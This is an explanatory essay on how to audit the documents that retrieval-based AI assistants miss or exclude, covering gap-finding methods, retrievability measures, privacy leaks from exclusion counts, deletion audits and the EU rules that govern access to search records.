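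In a deletion test on 91 MuSiQue questions, the researchers removed one, two or all of the relevant passages from the assistant's first ten results. The audit recovered 98.9%, 98.4% and 100% of them, respectively. The passages were easy to find because they were still in the index and the retriever had ranked each of them in the top ten for the original question. The three versions of the test were nearly identical, because 62 of the questions had only one relevant passage to remove. Total recall still fell by 11 to 13 points, since a poorer first answer gave the audit fewer leads to other documents.

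### Cost and live use

Auditing one question takes 250 to 500 language model calls, about 97% of them to judge passages. On the test collections, mostly using GPT-4.1, this cost between $0.59 and $2.05 per question. Switching to a smaller model cut the cost on HotPotQA by more than three quarters and reduced recall by half a point. At the original prices, auditing all 5,000 of the manufacturer's daily questions would cost about $3,000 to $10,000 a day, while a sample of 200 would cost $118 to $410.

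The two live trials used 200 questions each. One assistant searches about 123 million passages of news, internal research and regulatory filings, and the other searches about 70 million passages of news. The median costs were $1.68 and $1.79 per question, though one long briefing request cost $24.86. Annotators examined 180 passages that the audit had marked as filling a gap and found new information in 73.9%, so about a quarter were false alarms. The sample included only passages the judge had accepted, so it doesn't show how many real gaps the judge rejected.

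Fewer than 30% of the live audits stopped because a round found nothing new. The rest reached the limit on rounds or topics. One audit that stopped by itself was for the question "idr news", about the Indonesian rupiah. The assistant's answer covered central bank policy and exchange rate forecasts. The audit's first round added five topics, such as the effect of a weak rupiah on property developers' debts, and its second round added none. Nearly any answer to such a question leaves something out, and whether the user would have wanted the extra topics is a matter of judgement.

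### Where the probing falls short

An operator without labelled questions can't calculate recall, so Re:CAP provides two substitutes. These are the number of gaps per question and the gap rate, which Joshi and colleagues define as the number of gaps divided by the total number of topics on the final list.

Neither the gap rate nor the number of gaps distinguishes well between better and worse retrievers. With both keyword and hybrid search, the gap rate stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 on MuSiQue and between 0.96 and 0.98 on a large web collection. Replacing keyword search with hybrid search reduced the number of gaps by only 0.28 on average, while repeated runs of the same system varied with a standard deviation of 0.19. The researchers advise operators to investigate if recall drops by five points, but a company can't measure that drop without labelled questions.

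The live gap rates, 0.991 and 0.955, are also hard to reconcile with the definition. The paper reports that 189 of the first assistant's 200 questions had a gap rate of exactly 1, which should mean that every topic listed for those questions came from the probing. All the topics from the original answers would then have to belong to the other 11 questions. At a limit of 50 topics per question, that allows at most 550, but the original answers contributed 1,101. The researchers must have calculated the rate in some other way. Topics found by probing make up 77% of all topics, which is still a large share but leaves room to measure a change.

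More fundamentally, the audit can find only documents that its questions bring up. In the cases on HotPotQA, MuSiQue and the small news collection where the audit did worse than a plain keyword search of the same length, it missed 64 relevant documents. Of these, 61 (95.3%) never came up as candidates, and the judge wrongly rejected the other three. The sample is small, but it suggests that better questions would help much more than a better judge.

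The audit also bases its questions on the answer it is checking, so an error in that answer can lead it to ask about the wrong things. One test question was about the nationality of the star of three films. The assistant wrongly named Toma Caragiu, a Romanian actor who was in none of them. The audit's published questions are all about Caragiu, and it never found the actual star, Zoe Kazan.

Two of the method's rules don't suit the QX-417 question well. The judge compares information by topic, so if the answer already mentions one cold-weather failure, the judge may treat a second as a repeat. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a finer measure for anyone who needs every instance. The method also discards passages judged to contradict what is known. If the assistant answered that the seal had never failed, the method might discard a report of a crack. An operator investigating failures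 should keep the contradicting passages and have someone read them first.

Finally, the content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, where the tests ran, blocked a small share of the judging requests. Passages in those requests got no verdict, so the audit silently dropped them, even if they would have filled a gap. Joshi and colleagues consider the effect small, but the filter blocks requests based on their content, so the losses may be concentrated in a few sensitive subjects. Listing every blocked passage for a person to read would fix this.

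### Whether better retrieval gives fuller answers

Additional relevant passages help the employee only if they improve the answer. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Relevance* by combining 15 retrieval set-ups with several ways of writing a report from the results. Human assessors had listed the facts a complete answer should contain, and the researchers measured the share of those facts that appeared in the retrieved documents and in the finished report.

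The table compares a plain keyword search with a much stronger system that combines three search methods and reranks the results. The questions come from a set of 19 requests for reports based on foreign-language news.

| | Keyword search | Fused and reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the top 20 documents | 54.5% | 85.2% |
| Facts in the report, one search | 44.9% | 61.1% |
| Facts in the report, three searches | 52.7% | 59.9% |
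| Facts in the report, ten searches | 57.0% | 59.7% |
| Facts in the report, repeated searches to fill gaps | 49.0% | 54.6% |

With one search per report, about half of the improvement in retrieval reached the reader. With ten searches, hardly any did, because the extra searches made up for most of the weakness of keyword search. The system that searched repeatedly did best with keyword search and a reranker (57.4%), and its results were only weakly related to retriever quality. With only 19 requests, differences of a few points may be noise.

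The link is weaker for individual questions, where the correlation between the coverage of the retrieved documents and the coverage of the report ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 across the different ways of writing reports. An ordinary relevance score, which gives full credit to ten documents that repeat the same fact, had almost no correlation with report coverage on the news requests. The correlation was stronger on a second set of shorter, simpler questions. Operators therefore have a reason to count the distinct facts retrieved as well as the relevant passages.

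In a test with video, better retrieval was associated with slightly lower coverage but more accurate articles. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model wrote partly from what it had learned in training, since the events were major news between 2015 and 2023. An assistant answering from a manufacturer's private files would not have learned their contents in training.

### Documents that few questions reach

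Re:CAP starts from a question and looks for missing documents. An auditor can also start from a document and ask how many questions would bring it up. Azzopardi and Vinay introduced this measure, retrievability, in 2008. In the form that Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, give it, the retrievability of document d is

r(d) = Σ o(q) · f(k, c)

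The sum runs over a large set of queries. The weight o(q) reflects how likely each query is, k is the document's rank for that query, and f is 1 if the rank is within the cutoff c and 0 otherwise. With equal weights of 1, r(d) is the number of queries that retrieve the document. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) instead weights each query by the number of users who issued it.

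The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, summarises how unevenly retrievability is spread over N documents:

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) · r(dᵢ) / (N · Σ r(dᵢ))

Here i is the document's position when documents are sorted from least to most retrievable. A value of 0 means all documents are equally retrievable, and values near 1 mean a few documents take nearly all the places.

Suppose an index contains five documents, and ten queries each retrieve two of them.

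| Document | Times retrieved | i | 2i − N − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page six | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Test log | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Product sheet | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair manual | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Winter maintenance note | 9 | 5 | 4 | 36 |

The products add up to 46, so G = 46 / (5 × 20) = 0.46.

This number alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. If nine of the ten queries were about winter maintenance, the note should have appeared nine times. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) argue in *T-Retrievability* that the usual measure can penalise a retriever for returning some documents more often because they are relevant to more queries. They ran about 100,000 real search queries over 8.8 million web passages. BM25 had a Gini coefficient of 0.47, against 0.39 for SPLADE, a neural retriever. When they grouped the queries into 5,000 topics and averaged the coefficients within each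 topic, the order reversed, with 0.29 for BM25 and 0.31 for SPLADE.

*Findability* (2023) deals with the objection more directly by counting only the queries to which a document is relevant. If three of the ten queries were about cracked seals, the system would have retrieved page six for none of them, which is a fault no matter how popular the winter note is. But someone has to decide which queries each passage is relevant to, which is a lot of work for a million passages.

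The choice of queries also matters. Researchers often lack real search logs, so they make up queries from common words and phrases in the documents. Sinha and colleagues found almost no correlation between documents' scores from such queries and their scores from real ones. For one collection of news articles, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.31 to 0.46 across four sets of artificial queries but was 0.60 with real queries from AOL users.

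The manufacturer has about 150,000 real questions a month. If it counts only the ten passages read for each question, each of the 1,200,000 passages appears 1.25 times a month on average. Even if the system picked passages at random, about 29% would never appear in a given month, so a count of zero would mean little. If the manufacturer instead counts the 1,000 candidates for each question, the average rises to 125, and a passage that never appears is unusual. Such a passage may be irrelevant to everything people asked, but a list of them is a good place to start looking for broken text, missing part numbers and badly cut tables.

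### Predicting blind spots from an embedding

*With Argus Eyes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attempt to identify hard-to-retrieve subjects before anyone asks a question. For the paper, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues sampled people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and represented each by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article.

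The queries for each entity were the entities that Wikidata links to it. For example, a search for "Romanesque architecture" should find a church called St. Martin's. The church's paragraph was placed in a pool with 799 others that had no direct link to the query, and the retriever succeeded if it ranked that paragraph in the top 50. An entity's retrieval probability score is the share of its queries for which the retriever succeeds.

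Contriever, an older embedding model, averaged about 0.11. The researchers conclude that nearly 90% of valid opportunities to retrieve a random entity fail. Picking at random would score 50/800, or about 0.06, so Contriever did less than twice as well as chance. But another table in the paper implies that Contriever averaged 0.23 in that test, because guessing zero for every entity gave an average error of 0.23, and the error of a zero guess equals the score itself. By the same reasoning, ReasonIR-8B, a newer model, averaged 0.50.

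The researchers then trained a small model for each retriever to predict an entity's score from its embedding alone. They also tested whether the predictions put entities in the right band (low, middle or high). The last row of the table shows how often someone would be right by always guessing the most common band.

| | Contriever | ReasonIR-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual scores | 0.66 | 0.78 |
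| Entities placed in the right band | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Always guessing the most common band | 75.3% | 42.9% |

The correlations show that the embeddings contain information about which entities are hard to retrieve. But Contriever's 79.5% is only about four points better than always guessing "low". ReasonIR's result is stronger, although its figure is lower.

The artificial pools limit what the scores mean for a working system, whose index has far more than 800 passages, including many competing passages on the same subject. The queries were also Wikipedia paragraphs about linked entities rather than questions, and the link could be as loose as that between a village and its country. A user would probably not mind if a search for "France" missed one particular village. The researchers also compared their predictions with real search tests. In some tests, the relevant documents that a retriever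 found had higher scores than the ones it missed, and in others they had lower scores.

The remedy, called Argus, scans each document for named entities, flags those with a predicted score below 0.3, and looks them up in Wikipedia. It then indexes extra copies of the document with the Wikipedia text added. Across eight retrievers, this raised a standard ranking score (out of 100) by an average of 3.4 points on one benchmark, 6.8 on another and 1.7 on a third.

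It is less clear how much of this comes from the prediction. On part of the first benchmark, Argus raised the score of the retriever BGE-M3 from 10.4 to 13.9, while random Wikipedia text raised it only to 10.9. Adding text for every entity gave 12.6 in one comparison and 13.3 in another. But the predictor had flagged 95% of the entities in that benchmark for BGE-M3, so Argus and the untargeted version added text for nearly the same entities.

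The manufacturer could not use Wikipedia to explain the QX-417, though its own parts catalogue might work. Even then, Argus would not fix page six, because the passage never names the part and so there is nothing to flag.

### Testing from outside

All the methods so far need access to the retriever, its embeddings or at least the passages it returned. People who see only the finished answer can still run experiments, starting with a document they know is in the collection.

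An employee who is allowed to upload files could plant a short test report about an invented part and ask the assistant about it. If the answer contains the invented result, the passage was indexed, retrieved and used. If it doesn't, the file may not have been indexed, the passage may have ranked too low, or the model may have ignored it. Asking again in the exact words of the passage helps to narrow down the cause. If the assistant finds the passage this time, the file is in the index and the wording of the first question probably caused the miss.

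Planting documents in pairs can also test a suspected cause. Suppose the employee invents 20 parts and writes two reports for each, with different results. One report gives the part number beside the result, and the other gives it only in the title, pages earlier. Suppose the assistant then finds 18 results of the first kind and 9 of the second, and never finds the second kind alone. In nine pairs, it found only the first kind. If the position of the number made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. The operator could then fix the indexing for every report without knowing which real ones had been missed.

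Planted documents have to be harmless, since a colleague might retrieve one and believe it. Inside a company, the operator can restrict them to test accounts and delete them afterwards. On the open web, a tester should publish something true but obscure.

Rewording a question is easier and amounts to doing Re:CAP by hand. The employee could ask about cracked seals, winter returns and cold-chamber tests, and collect the sources from each answer. Web assistants may cite different sources even when the question stays the same, so the employee would also need to repeat the original question for a fair comparison. If five repeats yield 9 different pages in total and five rewordings yield 21, the wording probably accounts for much of the difference.

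Comparing several assistants can reveal pages that one of them never cites. *Synthetic Sources?*, the study that put 712 questions to four products, shows how researchers can do this on a large scale without anyone's permission. But a difference between two products is weak evidence of a fault. Grossman and colleagues found that even Google's own search results, AI Overviews and Gemini share few sources, so any one of them will often miss a good page. Someone still has to read the missing page and decide whether it would have improved the answer. These comparisons also can't detect a page that all the products miss, or show whether a product read a page it didn't cite.

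Publishers can detect missed documents more easily than most outsiders because they know what their own pages contain. A seal manufacturer could collect questions that its pages answer, ask an assistant each one several times, and record how often it cites the right page. This measures retrievability for one publisher, using citations instead of ranks. Customers' emails are a better source of questions than the pages themselves, because questions written from a page tend to repeat its wording, which makes the page look easier to find than it is.

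The publisher can also check its server logs, which record visits from crawlers that identify themselves. If the search engine's crawler has never fetched a page, ranking probably isn't why the page is missing. If the crawler has fetched it but the assistant never cites it, the publisher can't tell whether the page ranked too low or the model received it but didn't cite it.

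## Who should be able to inspect what was excluded

Tests from outside end at the citations, because the operator holds the candidate list, the filters and the index. Anyone else who wants to inspect what the system left out needs the operator's consent or a legal right. The argument for giving them access is short:

1. How far anyone should trust an answer depends on whether the system had contrary evidence available and dropped it.
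2. The answer doesn't reveal this.
3. The operator can record it cheaply.
4. Therefore, someone independent of the operator should be able to look.

### How well the argument holds up

People trust a good librarian because of the librarian's record, without asking for a list of the books left on the shelf. An assistant could earn trust in the same way, but only if someone has measured its record on similar questions, and an average score can hide subjects that nobody tested. The case for letting users see what was excluded is strongest when they ask whether something has ever happened, or when the documents disagree. An employee who wants the torque setting for a bolt needs only one correct passage. But if the employee asks whether the QX-417 seal has ever failed in cold weather, a single excluded report of a crack could change the answer, however many passages describe seals that held.

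One objection to the second premise is that a careful assistant could mention disagreement between its sources, but it can do this only for passages it has read. The model did not read page six of the test report, so it can add only that its search was incomplete. That is true of every answer, so it doesn't help the employee judge this one.

The third premise holds for storage. At the prices assumed earlier, keeping a year of candidate lists for the manufacturer's 5,000 questions a day would cost about a dollar a month, and keeping a year of nightly index copies about $60 a month. But storage is the smallest part of the cost. The records contain employees' questions and the text of restricted passages, so someone has to secure them, and lawyers may demand them after an accident. These are good reasons to delete records on a schedule and limit who can open them, but poor reasons to keep none,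 because a company's fear of what a court would find in its records gives outsiders a reason to want them. The premise is weaker for web assistants, whose operators can't record candidates that the search engine never passes on.

The argument for an independent inspector is also missing a premise, that the operator may gain from an omission or from not looking. The manufacturer wants its staff to find reports of cracked seals, so it could inspect its own records and fix what it finds. It might have a reason not to if a seal injures someone and page six shows that the company knew about the crack. On the web, this conflict of interest may be more common. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report OpenAI's announcement this summer that advertisers across Europe would be able to place ads in ChatGPT. The announcement isn't evidence that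 advertising affects which pages ChatGPT reads, but it is a reason to let someone other than OpenAI check.

### Four grounds for refusing

An operator may fear that people who learn the ranking criteria will use them to push their own documents up. The risk depends on how much the operator discloses and to whom. One candidate list shows the order for one question, but with thousands of lists a publisher could train a model to imitate the ranker, much as Chandna and Sen did with a simple classifier, and then test pages against the imitation. This is a good reason not to give publishers records in bulk, but a weak reason to withhold them from an auditor who owes a duty of confidentiality and has no pages to promote.

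Disclosure could also expose trade secrets, because a competitor could train on the same lists. But a court or regulator can examine a secret without making it public. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered this in a dispute over automated credit scoring. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as an automatic shield need revision. An operator can also withhold only the parts that are secret. The reranker's weights may be worth protecting, but the title of a report that ranked eleventh reveals very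 little about them.

Confidentiality is harder to handle because it protects people other than the operator. Some of the excluded documents are restricted for good reason, and users' questions can be as sensitive as the documents. An employee who asks whether the company can dismiss someone on sick leave has revealed something private, even if every passage in the answer comes from the public handbook. Ansari raises this problem for AI regulation generally, where monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't.

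Removing names from the records may not keep users anonymous. To check whether the permission filter worked, an auditor needs to know which files the user could open, and in a small department, only one person may have that exact combination of rights. The operator could replace the list of rights with a code for each group of users and give auditors the full list only for the runs they examine closely.

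The last ground for withholding the list is overload. Nobody wants 990 rejected passages under every answer, and most people would stop looking at them after a few days. That is a reason to hide the list by default, but not to refuse it to an employee who asks for it or an auditor who will sample it.

### Three documents about a colleague

Suppose an employee asks the assistant what a colleague, Karin Holm, worked on last year. The assistant answers from project files and adds, "You don't have access to three other documents that match this question." The notice is accurate, and it lets the employee know that the documents exist.

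A follow-up can reveal much more. The employee asks about "Karin Holm misconduct investigation" and again gets a count of three. Suppose that 2% of employees are under investigation and that all of them have at least three such documents. Suppose also that 1% of the others do, perhaps as witnesses. The chance that Holm is under investigation is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 67%

Before the notice, the probability of an investigation was 2%, and the employee hasn't read any of the files. A count of zero would also have been informative, because it would have ruled out an investigation.

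Rounding the count helps only if the assistant shows "fewer than ten" to everybody, including people with no restricted files. A safer option is to attach the same notice to every answer, whatever the question, saying that the answer draws only on files the employee may open and that the index holds roughly 200,000 other passages. This total should also be rounded, because if an exact figure rose by three the day after a tense meeting, people would start guessing why.

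A system that checks permissions after the search, as OpenFGA recommends, can also reveal how many sources were barred, even if it displays no notice. An employee who usually sees ten sources and now sees seven can work out that three were barred. The operator can prevent this by filling the empty places with the next permitted passages, or by filtering before the search, as the manufacturer does. OpenFGA also points out that the same question correctly gets different answers for different users, so two employees who compare answers may notice what one of them is missing.

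Saying nothing to the employee about restricted files can also do harm, because one of them might be a safety report that the employee urgently needs. The assistant could run a second search over the restricted passages and alert the owner of any close match, who could then decide whether to share it. The employee would learn nothing unless the owner chose to get in touch. But the owner would learn that someone had asked, so the operator would have to tell employees in advance that this could happen. Most people would probably accept that for questions about seals, but the operator should leave the second search off for questions about colleagues.

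### Showing that barred material stayed out

An operator that keeps documents from people may have to prove that it succeeded. Holm might want evidence that nobody learned about her file through the assistant. A retrieval trace can show that no passage from the file entered a prompt, but that may not be enough evidence.

*Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between records and facts. Operators delete or block records, such as files or web pages, but the harm comes from a fact that appears in an answer. In the paper's example, one record states that Alice works at Acme Corp, that Bob is her colleague, and that Alice has Condition X. A new policy forbids disclosing the condition, but the rest of the record is still useful. An assistant that refuses to answer "What is Alice's medical condition?" might still mention Alice's health when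 asked "Who is Bob?"

Even deleting the whole record may not keep the system from revealing what was in it. A copy may survive in a cache or as an embedding, other documents may imply the same information, and the language model may have learned it in training. Tavakoli and Sanderson mention a report that OpenAI's file search returned snippets from a file a developer had already deleted.

In their audit, the auditor asks three versions of a system the same questions. The first is the original, before the restriction. In the second, the operator has deleted the forbidden records and rebuilt the index. In the third, the index is unchanged, but a filter removes the forbidden records from each set of results and moves up the next permitted ones. Some questions are meant to draw out the forbidden facts. Others are legitimate and should still be answered, so an operator can't pass by making the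 system refuse everything. The auditor needs to see only the search results, citations and answers.

The experiment used Wikipedia pages, keyword search and a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. It included 1,000 questions about forbidden facts and 8,268 legitimate questions.

| | Before | After deletion | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that disclosed the forbidden fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
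| Refusals to answer | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Answers with a citation, leaving out refusals | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Search quality on legitimate questions | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

The title *Deletion Isn't Enough* somewhat overstates these results, in which deletion removed about 97% of the disclosures. Refusals don't explain the drop, because disclosures also fell from about 19% to 0.7% among the questions the system answered. But five answers out of 1,000 still contained a fact that the system no longer had any record of, and that may be too many when the fact is a medical condition. The difference between deletion and filtering is too small to mean much, as the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.2 to 1.4% and 0.5 to 2.0%).

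Citations became nearly useless as evidence. In one kind of failure, the system retrieved only permitted pages, then stated a person's birthplace, which was forbidden information, without citing a source. An auditor who checked only the search results and citations would have missed the failure.

Search quality fell under the filter, as measured by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant page), and the fall is hard to explain. Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute it to weaker pages moving up to fill the gaps. But removing forbidden pages can only move the remaining pages up, and the relevant pages for these questions were not forbidden. The filter may have also removed pages that were not forbidden.

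Tavakoli and Sanderson present the numbers as an illustration from one simple system, and the risks would be different at the manufacturer. Llama had probably seen most of Wikipedia in training, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to have seen Holm's file. The file is more likely to leak through a stale copy in the index, a permission that somebody forgot to update, or an email that repeats its contents.

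A short test that finds no disclosures also proves little. If an auditor asks 300 questions and finds none, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The auditor also can't recognise a disclosure without knowing the forbidden fact, so someone has to tell the auditor about Holm's investigation to check that the assistant doesn't reveal it.

### What each party could see

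| Who | What they could usefully inspect | What they could establish | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Near misses they may read, and the rules that applied | Whether the answer passed over something that matters to them | Counts of barred files reveal that the files exist |
| Operator | Everything it stored | Which stage dropped a document, and what would fix it | It may not look, or may not tell |
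| Regulator, auditor or vetted researcher | Traces and index snapshots, under confidentiality | Whether a fault or a policy affects many users | A second set of people sees private questions and files |
| Author of an excluded document | How often the system considered and read that document | Whether the system keeps missing it | Colleagues' questions leak, and web publishers learn to manipulate the ranking |

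The operator's own access is a risk because a trace holds the text of every passage the model read, including passages from files that only the directors may open. An engineer who maintains the assistant and can read all its traces has, in effect, the directors' permissions. The trace store therefore needs rules at least as strict as those for the most sensitive file in it. Otherwise, staff could use a record meant to make the assistant accountable to get around the company's access controls.

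A document's author already knows its contents, so the operator doesn't need to hide them from that person. The engineer who wrote page six could receive a monthly note that the passage was a candidate 40 times but was never passed to the model. That would be enough to prompt a repair, such as adding the part number. The operator should leave users' questions out of the note and suppress small counts. If a restricted memo about a reorganisation was a candidate only once last month, its author may well guess who was asking.

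Regulators and researchers outside the company need different kinds of access. A regulator investigating an accident needs the full trace of one run and may be able to order the operator to preserve it. A researcher who suspects that an assistant underrepresents small news sites needs thousands of traces, but not the users' identities. Both should choose which runs they examine, because an operator could pass an inspection by selecting runs that make its system look good.

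### Counts for users, traces for auditors

A natural compromise is to give users a count of exclusions by reason and give auditors the full traces. For the QX-417 question, the employee might see this:

| | Passages |
|---|---|
| You may not read | 200,000 |
| Never reached the candidate list | 999,000 |
| Below the cutoff | 990 |
| Read by the model | 10 |

The employee would see almost the same table for a question about holiday pay, because the candidate list always has 1,000 places and the read set always has ten. These counts reflect the system's settings rather than the answer. Knowing how many relevant passages were excluded would help, but the system doesn't have that number.

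The compromise is also too strict about near misses. The employee is allowed to read all 990 of them, so confidentiality is no reason to show a number instead of the passages. A button under the answer could open the list, with the closest passages first, so only people who pressed it would be overloaded.

The operator could go further and have a language model check the next hundred passages for anything that contradicts the answer. At the token price assumed earlier, this would cost less than a cent per question, or about $40 a day for all 5,000. Page six would be among those passages, though the model would need the report's title to recognise it. The model would also make mistakes, so the assistant should present the passages it flags as worth opening, not as corrections.

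Counts work for exclusions that follow a stated rule. If the system reports that "a date filter removed 14 passages from before 2020," the employee knows how many passages were removed and why, and can ask for the filter to be lifted. The operator should count only passages from files that the employee may read. For barred files, even a count by reason can reveal too much, as it did with Holm, so users should get only the standard sentence.

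Auditors' access makes up for what users can't see if it covers the index snapshots as well as the traces. The traces omit the twelve relevant passages that never became candidates. With a snapshot, an auditor can also search the barred passages and check that each was barred for a legitimate reason.

### What EU law requires

None of the main EU rules entitles users of an AI assistant to a list of what its search left out, though some come closer than others.

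| Rule | Who must comply | When it applies | Does it reach documents left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, record-keeping | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | It doesn't mention them |
| Digital Services Act, main ranking parameters | Online platforms with recommender systems | Now | No |
| Digital Services Act, vetted researchers | Very large platforms and search engines | For ChatGPT, from January 2027 | Possibly, on request |
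| Platform-to-business rules | Search engines and online marketplaces | Since July 2020, with repeal proposed | Only websites demoted or removed after a complaint |
| Data protection law, automated decisions | Organisations that decide about people automatically | Now | Not directly |

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or identify people by their faces. They probably would not cover an assistant that searches product files. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the text as amended in July, shows that the recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act does not specify whether these events include rejected search results.

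The EU AI Act lists specific records for remote biometric identification, which, like RAG, searches a database. The system must log the database it searched and the input data that led to a match. The list omits inputs that led to no match, although an investigator would need them to find a missed match.

Under Article 13, the supplier must give the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, enough information to interpret its output and to collect and read its logs. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A manufacturer that builds its own assistant could be both supplier and deployer. None of these duties requires either of them to give the logs to the person who asked the question. Deployers of many high-risk systems must tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them, but that duty doesn't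 require them to disclose which documents the system used.

Another duty, in Article 26, may apply more broadly, though it doesn't mention retrieval. It requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control it. The definition of input data reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers data that a system acquires and bases its output on, which arguably includes retrieved passages. If so, the deployer of a high-risk assistant might breach this duty if the retriever kept leaving out unfavourable reports. A regulator would then need to examine the excluded reports to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

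These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It focuses mainly on how people delegate to and oversee the system.

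The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole charge of enforcing the AI Act for AI systems built into very large search engines. The office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and keep any data needed to assess compliance. It can appoint outside experts and auditors to help. The office could use these powers to examine a candidate list or an index snapshot, but only to check compliance with the Act.

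For AI search, the Digital Services Act is more promising. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number using ChatGPT's search at 159.1 million. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, undergo independent audits, and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because the law names media pluralism as something to protect. They also argue that it may cover the chat function, which doesn't always search the web.

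Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to help them understand such risks. That purpose doesn't limit them to the pages ChatGPT displayed, so a researcher could ask for candidate lists to find out whether ChatGPT's search neglects small publishers. OpenAI could object that a request endangers trade secrets or security, and it can't hand over lists it never stored. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) is open to researchers without vetting, but it covers only data publicly accessible on the service's interface, which leaves out everything the search rejected.

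Article 27 of the Act, which requires online platforms that recommend content to publish their main ranking parameters, is less useful here. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which the Act treats separately. Even if Article 27 applied, OpenAI could comply by describing its most important criteria in general terms and explaining why they are important, and a publisher would still not know why a particular page was missing.

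Article 5 of the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires search engines to publish the main parameters of their ranking, though they needn't reveal their algorithms or anything that would make manipulation reasonably certain. If a search engine demotes or removes a business's website because a third party complained, the business can inspect the complaint. A business whose page simply ranked too low has no such right. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so a publisher should check whether it is still in force before relying on it.

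The credit-scoring ruling concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found their credit insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the customer can tell which personal data it used. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes.

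This ruling doesn't help the employee asking about a seal, because the answer isn't a decision about a person. It could help someone who was the subject of an automated decision based on retrieved data. Suppose a lender's system retrieves ten passages from an applicant's file, misses the one showing that an old debt was repaid, and automatically refuses the loan. The explanation has to cover the data the system used, which doesn't include the missing passage. But the same law also entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The applicant could compare that copy with the explanation and find that the explanation leaves out the repayment.
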